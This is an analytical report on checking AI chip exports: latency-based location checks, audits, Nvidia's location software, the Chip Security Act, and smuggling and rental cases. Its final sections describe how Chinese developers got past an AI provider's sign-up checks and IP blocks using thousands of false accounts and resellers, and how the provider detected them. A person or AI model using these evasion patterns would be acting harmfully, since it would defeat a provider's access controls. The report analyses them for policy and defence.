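Delivery records show where chips were first sent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests picking chips at random and tracing each one through shipping papers, warehouse receipts and the data centre's intake records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge documents and chips are hard to trace once they reach small resellers abroad. Leases and power contracts are harder to fake because they involve a landlord or an electricity company, but a power bill doesn't show whether the electricity ran AI chips or other servers.

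An inspector on site can read the chips' serial numbers but needs a list to compare them with. BIS's files show how many chips an exporter has shipped to a customer over time, but not how many are in the building now. Only data centres in a special BIS approval programme have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

An inspector with a good list of the chips' serial numbers can detect a large theft by checking a small sample. Suppose a data centre should have 2,000 chips and 200 are gone. If the inspector looks for 30 randomly chosen serial numbers, the chance of finding at least one missing is 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 20 chips are gone, the chance is 26%.

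The serial numbers may also be on the wrong machines. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to check the credentials of the people who show them round.

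Nvidia checks customers' sites itself. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had blocked some of these checks, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said that chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up.

Government inspectors are scarce. In 2025, BIS had one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australia. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not be enough. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors, which it does not do now. An auditor could also direct a live video tour remotely, though staged or AI-generated footage might fool them. They also suggest picking a chip at random and telling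 the owner to send it back at short notice. They rate this as highly effective, but nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

### Timing a signed reply

A chip could in theory report its own position using GPS. But satellite signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes, and they are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites researchers who did it for about $200. IAPS favours a method based on how long the chip takes to answer a message:

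1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number, which nobody can answer in advance, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key, which its maker designed never to leave the chip.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature, which shows which chip signed it.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

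Reply time converts to distance in the same way as when locating an IP address. At the speed of signals in fibre, a reply after *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 100 × *t* kilometres of the machine that sent the request, so a 5-millisecond reply puts it within 500 kilometres.

Radio signals are faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so an owner who used a radio link for part of the route could place the machines farther away than the fibre limit. A cautious regulator can allow for this by using 150 × *t* instead, which raises the limit from 500 kilometres to 750.

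A relay between the landmark and the chip can only add delay, so an owner can make the chip look farther from the landmark than it is, but not nearer. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far from one. Websites can use the same added delay to detect a customer's VPN.

### "In Malaysia, not in China"

Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Malaysia, not in China. To confirm this, the regulator needs a quick reply from the chip to a landmark in Malaysia. A slow reply to a landmark in Shanghai would not be enough, because the chip could be in Shanghai behind a connection that the owner had deliberately slowed.

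With a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, the reply doesn't even have to be very quick, because the nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometres away:

| Reply time | Greatest distance, fibre only | Greatest distance, allowing for radio | Rules out China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | Yes |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | Yes |
| 18 ms | 1,800 km | 2,700 km | Only if the whole route is fibre |
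| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

It is harder to show that the chip is in Malaysia and not in a neighbouring country. Singapore is about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and many Malaysian data centres are in Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore. Timing over the internet is unlikely to distinguish a chip in Johor from one in Singapore.

Chips close to a restricted country have to reply much faster. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in under 1 millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad. Signing the random number takes part of that time. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a forum post, estimates that signing takes less than a millisecond or a constant time. A regulator could subtract a known signing time, but only if the owner could not make the chip sign faster.

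### Slow replies from honest owners

Internet traffic often takes detours, so a slow reply isn't evidence of smuggling. IAPS gives the example of data that travels 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 kilometres away, by way of Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. After experimenting with real reply times, IAPS estimated that chips near a landmark might fail the test more than half the time under the cautious limit. Repeating the test helps if congestion caused the delay, since only the fastest reply counts, but not if the traffic always takes the same detour.

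A denser network of landmarks makes a short, direct route more likely. IAPS thought a software-only system to counter smuggling would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It also cited research that located machines with a median error of under 10 kilometres where landmarks were plentiful. Estimates this precise depend on how long traffic usually takes, but an owner can distort them by adding delay or using a private fibre line that is faster than the ordinary internet. Using the physical limit instead gives a larger area, but neither trick can make a distant chip appear to be inside it.

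*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports how well public measuring stations could locate one cloud machine. Reply times from 30 stations each confined the machine to a circle, the smallest with a radius of 3,168 kilometres. A circle that size centred on Kuala Lumpur would include Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Together, the measurements ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world and were consistent with the true one. Another station appeared to get a reply faster than physics allows because its registered location was wrong, so a regulator would also have to verify where the stations are.

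### Chips that do not answer

Smuggled chips are more likely to stop responding than to respond slowly, since their new owner has little reason to connect them to a landmark. But broken chips and chips still in their boxes don't respond either. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that timing reveals little about chips during shipping and storage, which is when the shell companies Grunewald describes send them on to China.

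Whoever runs the landmarks therefore needs a register of the chips expected to respond, and staff to follow up when one doesn't. If a regulator tracked 100,000 chips and 1% stopped responding in a month, it would have 1,000 cases to follow up. Avellar and Grunewald would use timing as the first check and have an auditor inspect, by video or in person, only when something looked wrong.

Signed replies would also make visits more useful. A replica server with a copied sticker has no key, so it can't sign a reply, and 2,000 valid signatures from different chips would give the inspector a count that doesn't depend on the owner's inventory. The inspector could also bring a landmark. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a landmark very close to a chip can locate it very precisely. A reply in 0.1 milliseconds, for example, would put the chip within 10 kilometres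 of the landmark, even if the inspector had been led to the wrong rack.

### If someone steals the key

If an owner extracts a chip's key, a computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign for a chip in Shanghai, and the landmark will get a quick and apparently valid reply. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip, as a smuggler would have, may be able to extract its key. Each chip has its own key, so hiding 2,000 chips would require 2,000 extractions, but a well-funded smuggler might find a way to repeat the process cheaply.

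Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by a fingerprint of the hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, their method recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy. It would need much larger tests before a regulator could rely on it to tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart.

The other remedy is to protect the key better, and how much protection is enough depends on the opponent. IAPS thinks basic security would be enough against a company that fears discovery and won't spend much on cheating. Shell companies and firms with links to hostile governments may spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught, and IAPS would require exceptionally secure software or hardware against them. Ansari argues that chips need to be tamper-evident, so that nobody can break in without leaving traces, rather than tamper-proof. Tamper-evident chips are easier to build, but somebody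 has to examine them for traces, so site visits are still necessary.

### Nvidia's location software

By September 2025, developers had demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer. Nvidia then built location checks into its software for monitoring data centres. In December 2025, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Installation was optional, which limited the software's use against smuggling, since smugglers would presumably not install it.

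On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. A sales executive at one of Nvidia's partners, which has an office in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would install the software if doing so helped customers get approval for chips.

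Nvidia gave no timetable in its announcement and did not explain exactly how it would establish locations during a government audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also did not disclose any penalties for customers who refuse. The software works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but its cryptographic check of a chip's identity covers only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The figure of 100,000 chips measures how widely customers have installed the software, not how often it would detect a chip that had moved.

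If Nvidia runs the servers and the database, BIS has to rely on Nvidia's word as well as the provider's. Nvidia has an interest in showing that it can control its products, but it also earns money from the customers it is checking. BIS could avoid relying on Nvidia by running some landmarks itself or having an accredited auditor run them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in May 2025, would require such checks by law. The August 2025 text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Commerce Department one year to require that advanced chips have a mechanism for verifying their location before they are exported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that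 the Super Micro indictment, a week before the vote, had given the bill new urgency.

By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

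The act may not lead to timing checks on every chip. As Eastland describes it, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, listed three acceptable mechanisms: signed replies to a landmark, periodic on-site audits, and certificates from American companies that kept secure control of their chips. Audits would suit data centres without an internet connection, but exporters who relied on them would face the same shortage of inspectors and the same risk of dummy servers.

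### Spying and remote shut-off

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group earlier objected that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's decision to make its software compulsory weakens that objection, at least for newer chips. Concerns about privacy and control are harder to settle. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as a backdoor, a hidden way into a customer's systems. Nvidia denies that they could.

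A timing check on its own reveals only that a certain chip is switched on and roughly how far it is from the landmark. It doesn't require access to the customer's code or data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version that reveals even less, in which the chip measures the delays itself and reports only that it is in a permitted area. Fleet Intelligence collects much more. Nvidia says a program on each server sends data to an online portal, where the operator can see how heavily its chips are being used and whether their power draw or temperature is abnormal. The program's code is public and it only reads data, according to TecnoAndroid, but the readings go to a service that Nvidia runs. A provider could reasonably accept the timing check but object to Fleet Intelligence's data collection.

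Critics also fear that makers could one day switch off chips that report their location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, replies that the bill forbids kill switches. But the wording it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A maker could still add one voluntarily, or a later law could require it. IAPS itself discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow down a chip that could not prove where it was. Region locking would be a separate feature, however, and a landmark can time a chip's reply without it.

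### Who is logged in

A signed reply is the same whoever is using the chip. The chips in Jakarta that INF Tech used from Shanghai would have passed a location test at any time, because they were in Jakarta. Chips that a provider in Johor rented to a company from Beijing would also have passed. Signed replies can help BIS check how many chips a data centre has, but BIS would still need the provider's customer records to apply the new chip rule to such rentals.

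## What have these checks caught and missed in AI so far?

Most of the Chinese companies known to have used restricted AI chips abroad rented them openly, at a time when US rules seemed to allow it. The data centres generally knew who their customers were, so better verification would not have stopped them. The best evidence of hidden customers comes from companies that sell access to AI models over the internet and refuse customers in China. One of them, Anthropic, has reported tens of thousands of false accounts that got past its sign-up checks.

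### Customers who gave their real names

The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Jakarta without having to deceive Indosat, the company that ran them. Indosat bought the 32 racks only after securing INF Tech as a customer, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation recounted by PC Gamer. It therefore knew the customer's name and home city before the machines arrived. INF Tech develops AI for finance and health care, and lawyers considered the rental completely legal, Tom's Hardware reports.

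An identity check would have confirmed what Indosat already knew, and a location check would have confirmed that the chips were in Jakarta, as everyone had said. Only a different rule could have stopped the rental. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 would have required a licence, because the racks come to nearly seven times its limit. BIS might also argue that the sale broke an older rule if INF Tech used more than half of the data centre's computing power, but INF Tech's share is not public.

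Much larger Chinese companies reportedly did the same, with Alibaba and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, training their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. A provider that rents chips to Alibaba under Alibaba's own name can learn where the company is headquartered without investigating who owns it.

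Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, signed a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia but walked away after the November rule came out, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). It had agreed to pay about half the price up front, compared with the usual 15% or so, which suggests that it badly wanted the chips. No one had to uncover Moonshot's identity, so the case points to the rule having an effect that an identity check alone could not have had. The evidence is thin, though, because the story comes from two anonymous people and concerns a single deal.

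Moonshot also looked in Europe, where it was in talks with at least one data centre about renting clusters of 8,000 or more chips, according to the CNBC report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. 8,000 B200s would total 288 million TPP, 24 times the new limit, so a European data centre would also need a licence.

### Chinese institutions and American clouds

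Some Chinese institutions got their computing power through intermediaries. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, was renting access to Nvidia A100 chips that it could not buy. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents and found that at least 11 Chinese institutions had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon's cloud business as the provider but had bought access from Chinese intermediaries rather than from Amazon.

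Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon account with access to A100 and H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that would pay for about 19 H100s for a month. Amazon said it complied with US law, and it probably did, since the law at the time covered exports of chips and not rentals.

The university had published its purchase in a Chinese procurement notice, and Reuters found it by starting from the universities. Amazon would have had the much harder task of starting from an intermediary's account and working out which of China's many universities and laboratories was using it. The identity rule that the US government proposed in January 2024 would have made foreign resellers verify their own customers' identities, which might have given Amazon the university's name.

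Knowing the name would have mattered only if a rule had depended on it. Egan and Heim's proposed ban on renting large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List could have covered iFlytek. A customer as small as the university would be far below the 2026 limit, unless BIS decides that providers must add small customers together.

### A new name for the same customer

A case in Malaysia is more troubling, because the data centre helped make its customer less visible. A Chinese AI developer, which the Wall Street Journal did not name, rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips. If each server held eight H100s, a common number, they would total about 38 million TPP. Mint's reprint of the story, *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, describes four engineers flying in from Beijing in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives, because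 sending it over the internet could have taken months.

The developer first used the data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began auditing the end users of their chips more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer then registered a company in Kuala Lumpur.

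Several of the usual checks would have found nothing wrong. The new company presumably had genuine registration papers, and engineers working in Malaysia would have had genuine Malaysian IP addresses. Egan and Heim list a large data transfer from China as a warning sign, but data carried in a suitcase doesn't appear in the records as one.

A question about its ultimate parent would have exposed the customer. The data centre already knew the answer, but Nvidia and its vendors may not have. The 2026 rule requires chip sellers to ask data centres this question. In a case like this one, the seller would be relying on an honest answer from the data centre that had suggested the new name.

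### Moonshot's disputed chips

US officials have accused Moonshot of doing more than openly renting computing power. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", Chiacu reported for Reuters.

The law treats acquiring servers differently from using someone else's. US rules already required a licence to send such chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever they were delivered. Renting the chips in Thailand would have resembled what INF Tech did in Indonesia. Kratsios published no evidence, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether he relied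 on delivery papers, customer records or intelligence.

Bloomberg found documents on another deal, filed with regulators in Beijing. According to these filings, Moonshot signed contracts in August 2026 to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips for 432 million yuan (about $65 million). That is 13.5 million yuan per server, roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*.

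The filings also said that the servers were in China, where the United States forbids sales of these chips without a licence. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens* reports that Moonshot disputed the documents' accuracy, and that the documents no longer mentioned Moonshot after Bloomberg contacted the company. It is unclear whether anyone had a licence. If the filings were right, the location of the chips mattered more than the identity of the customer. A timing check could have helped, but only if someone had been expecting a response from those particular chips.

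### Megaspeed

Three governments have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm that spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The firm is mainly suspected of sending some of the chips on to China, but nobody has proved this in public.

Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that US officials had noticed a mismatch between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. This simple comparison needs no information about who logs in, but it can't show where any missing chips went. They could have been in a warehouse or in a data centre that Megaspeed had not disclosed.

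The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Also in June, US agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments disclosed these dates on 16 November 2026 in a joint statement, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore has said it was already conducting its own inquiry when it learned of the American interest in June 2025, according to Jornal do Comércio's *EUA investigam Megaspeed desde 2024 por suspeitas ligadas a chips da Nvidia* (2026).

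Nvidia had checked who owned Megaspeed and found nothing wrong. In October 2025, four months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, an Nvidia spokesman told the New York Times that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had "no China shareholders". He added that Nvidia employees had visited Megaspeed that week and found no evidence of diversion, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which carries the newspaper's article.

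In the same month, a letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) to the Commerce Secretary called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese company. This doesn't contradict Nvidia's finding, because a spin-off can replace all its shareholders while keeping the same managers and customers. That is why BIS now wants companies to look at control as well as ownership.

Singapore's government says that Alice Huang had run and chaired Megaspeed and was among the people who controlled it. The Straits Times reports that police did not find enough evidence of a crime in suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Checking only the shareholders might not have shown how much influence she had.

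Nvidia's "no sell" list may not have stopped deliveries to the rest of the group. According to the New York Times, a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. If that is right, the department allowed shipments to a group it was investigating, and the chips did not evade a check.

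Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The joint American statement announced no charges against the company or Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List that month, but a listing requires only reasonable cause for concern, not proof in court. Singapore is still investigating the company and six people. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Singapore's inquiry concerns servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone somewhere else. Malaysia is looking into whether the chips left the country again.

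If the chips left Malaysia, signed replies from each chip could have revealed the move much earlier than an inspection. If they stayed there and Chinese companies rented them, investigators would have needed the customer records to decide whether the rentals broke any rule.

### Bans by country and by owner

Companies that sell access to an AI model can be stricter than the government. OpenAI did not offer its models in China, but some developers there used them anyway through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. In June 2024 OpenAI warned these developers that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. Because the block depended on where the traffic came from, it did not affect a Chinese company's office in Singapore. Microsoft also continued to sell access to OpenAI's models to eligible customers in China through Azure, its cloud service.

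In September 2025, Anthropic added an ownership test that excluded any customer more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another unsupported country, wherever the customer operates. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, in the low end of that range. To make that estimate, Anthropic must already have known who many of these customers were, so the ban probably worked well against companies that had never hidden their owners.

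Checking who owns a customer works less well if nobody discloses the owner. Anthropic says in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, that the Chinese AI developer MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious links to it. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the models' answers, because the shell company offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. That is suggestive, but a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere. Anthropic does not explain how it traced the shell company to MiniMax.

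### Networks of false accounts

Anthropic's main complaint is about "distillation", training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to do it with its model Claude without permission. It says Chinese developers reached Claude mainly through resellers, which ran large numbers of accounts under false identities and routed the traffic through other countries.

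The figures below come from the September report, Anthropic's earlier *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and a letter to two US senators that Music Business Worldwide describes in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. An exchange is one request and the model's answer.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
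| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | 22 April – 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May – July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May – July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
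| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | No figure |

All of these accounts got past whatever Anthropic checked at sign-up and its block on Chinese IP addresses. Most of the accounts that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic does business.

A limit on each account's use might have caught the Alibaba operation, which at its peak sent nearly 3 million requests a day through some 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. Moonshot's network relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. Many ordinary users send more than that, so Anthropic could have noticed Moonshot's accounts only by recognising that they belonged together. Cloud providers would face the same problem if one customer took out 20 medium-sized rentals under different names.

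Banning accounts did not end the campaigns. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. In February Anthropic attributed a total of about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and in July it counted 12.1 million in two weeks. Better detection may explain part of that increase, so the two figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate.

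The counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, but at least 122 million exchanges in the later count can't have been in the earlier one. Either they took place after 5 June, or Anthropic had not yet linked them to Alibaba when it wrote to the senators. Either way, most of the activity got past the checks for some time after Anthropic knew that Alibaba was a problem.

### From a cluster of accounts to a company's name

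To attribute a network, Anthropic had to work out which accounts acted together and then who was behind them. The first step uses signals that many online businesses have. Accounts linked to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Repetition also helped, because a single request for expert data analysis is unremarkable but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts stand out.

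None of this identifies a company, since a reseller in any country could produce the same patterns. To identify the companies, Anthropic says it relied on IP address matches, the infrastructure the accounts used and "request metadata" (information that accompanies a request). It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It linked another group of accounts to MiniMax partly by comparing the timing of their activity with the company's public product plans. Anthropic was watching those accounts when it released a new version of Claude, and within 24 hours they redirected nearly half their traffic to the new version. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

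Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in attributing these campaigns to particular companies. The combination of signals makes that plausible, since a match with one employee could reflect private use of Claude, but private use would not explain millions of similar requests. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the match. The number of accounts in a network also doesn't show how many one company controlled, because resellers can mix requests from different customers. One network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

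Companies can also get a model's answers without an account. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. An identity check could have correctly identified every Claude user and still missed SenseTime, because SenseTime was not the customer.

Anthropic now asks some users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. Most customers therefore don't have to show a passport. But Anthropic has to notice the account first, and a reseller whose staff hold genuine documents might pass.

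OpenAI has made a similar accusation, warning US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was targeting it and other leading American AI companies to copy their models, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since agreed to share information about such attempts, Music Business Worldwide reports, citing Bloomberg. This should help to identify resellers that use several companies' models, but Anthropic has asked Congress to make sharing easier because it thinks antitrust rules hinder it.

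### What users write

Anthropic can often read what its users write, which sometimes identifies them better than any document they could provide. In May 2026 its safety software blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on a virus. According to the application, the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military links, in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform's traffic came through the United States, so its IP addresses had not shown that the users were in those countries.

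Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days under new identities. The scientists also kept using Claude through partner companies with a "zero data retention" service, under which the provider does not keep the content of requests, so Anthropic no longer had the kind of evidence that had exposed the platform.

A provider that rents out bare machines is always in a similar position. It could compare payment methods, login addresses and the timing of different accounts' work, as Anthropic did, but it would not see the grant application, the repeated requests or most of the metadata that pointed to particular researchers. Anthropic's success in naming companies is therefore a poor guide to how well a cloud provider would identify customers who hid equally carefully.

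The content of a request can also mislead investigators about who runs an account. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if their own models had written them. One of those requests contained surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. That user had chosen Kimi, Moonshot's model, and had no reason to know that Claude was involved. Anyone who read only the request might have concluded that the Chinese military had an account with Anthropic, when the account's operator was working for Moonshot.

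### The accused companies' replies

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba had not responded when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests for comment sent outside normal business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

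China's Commerce Ministry has answered more fully, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said that the American accusations lacked any evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had sometimes appeared too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. None of these arguments addresses the accounts or who ran them. The timing argument is relevant to how much the Chinese models benefited from Claude, but not to whether their developers used it.

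Anthropic has a stake in the matter. It competes with these companies, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and uses the episodes to argue for tighter controls on chips. The US government's accusations add less support than they seem to, because it has published little of its evidence. Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to build its latest Kimi model. But according to Anthropic's report two months later, Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which Zhipu gave up.
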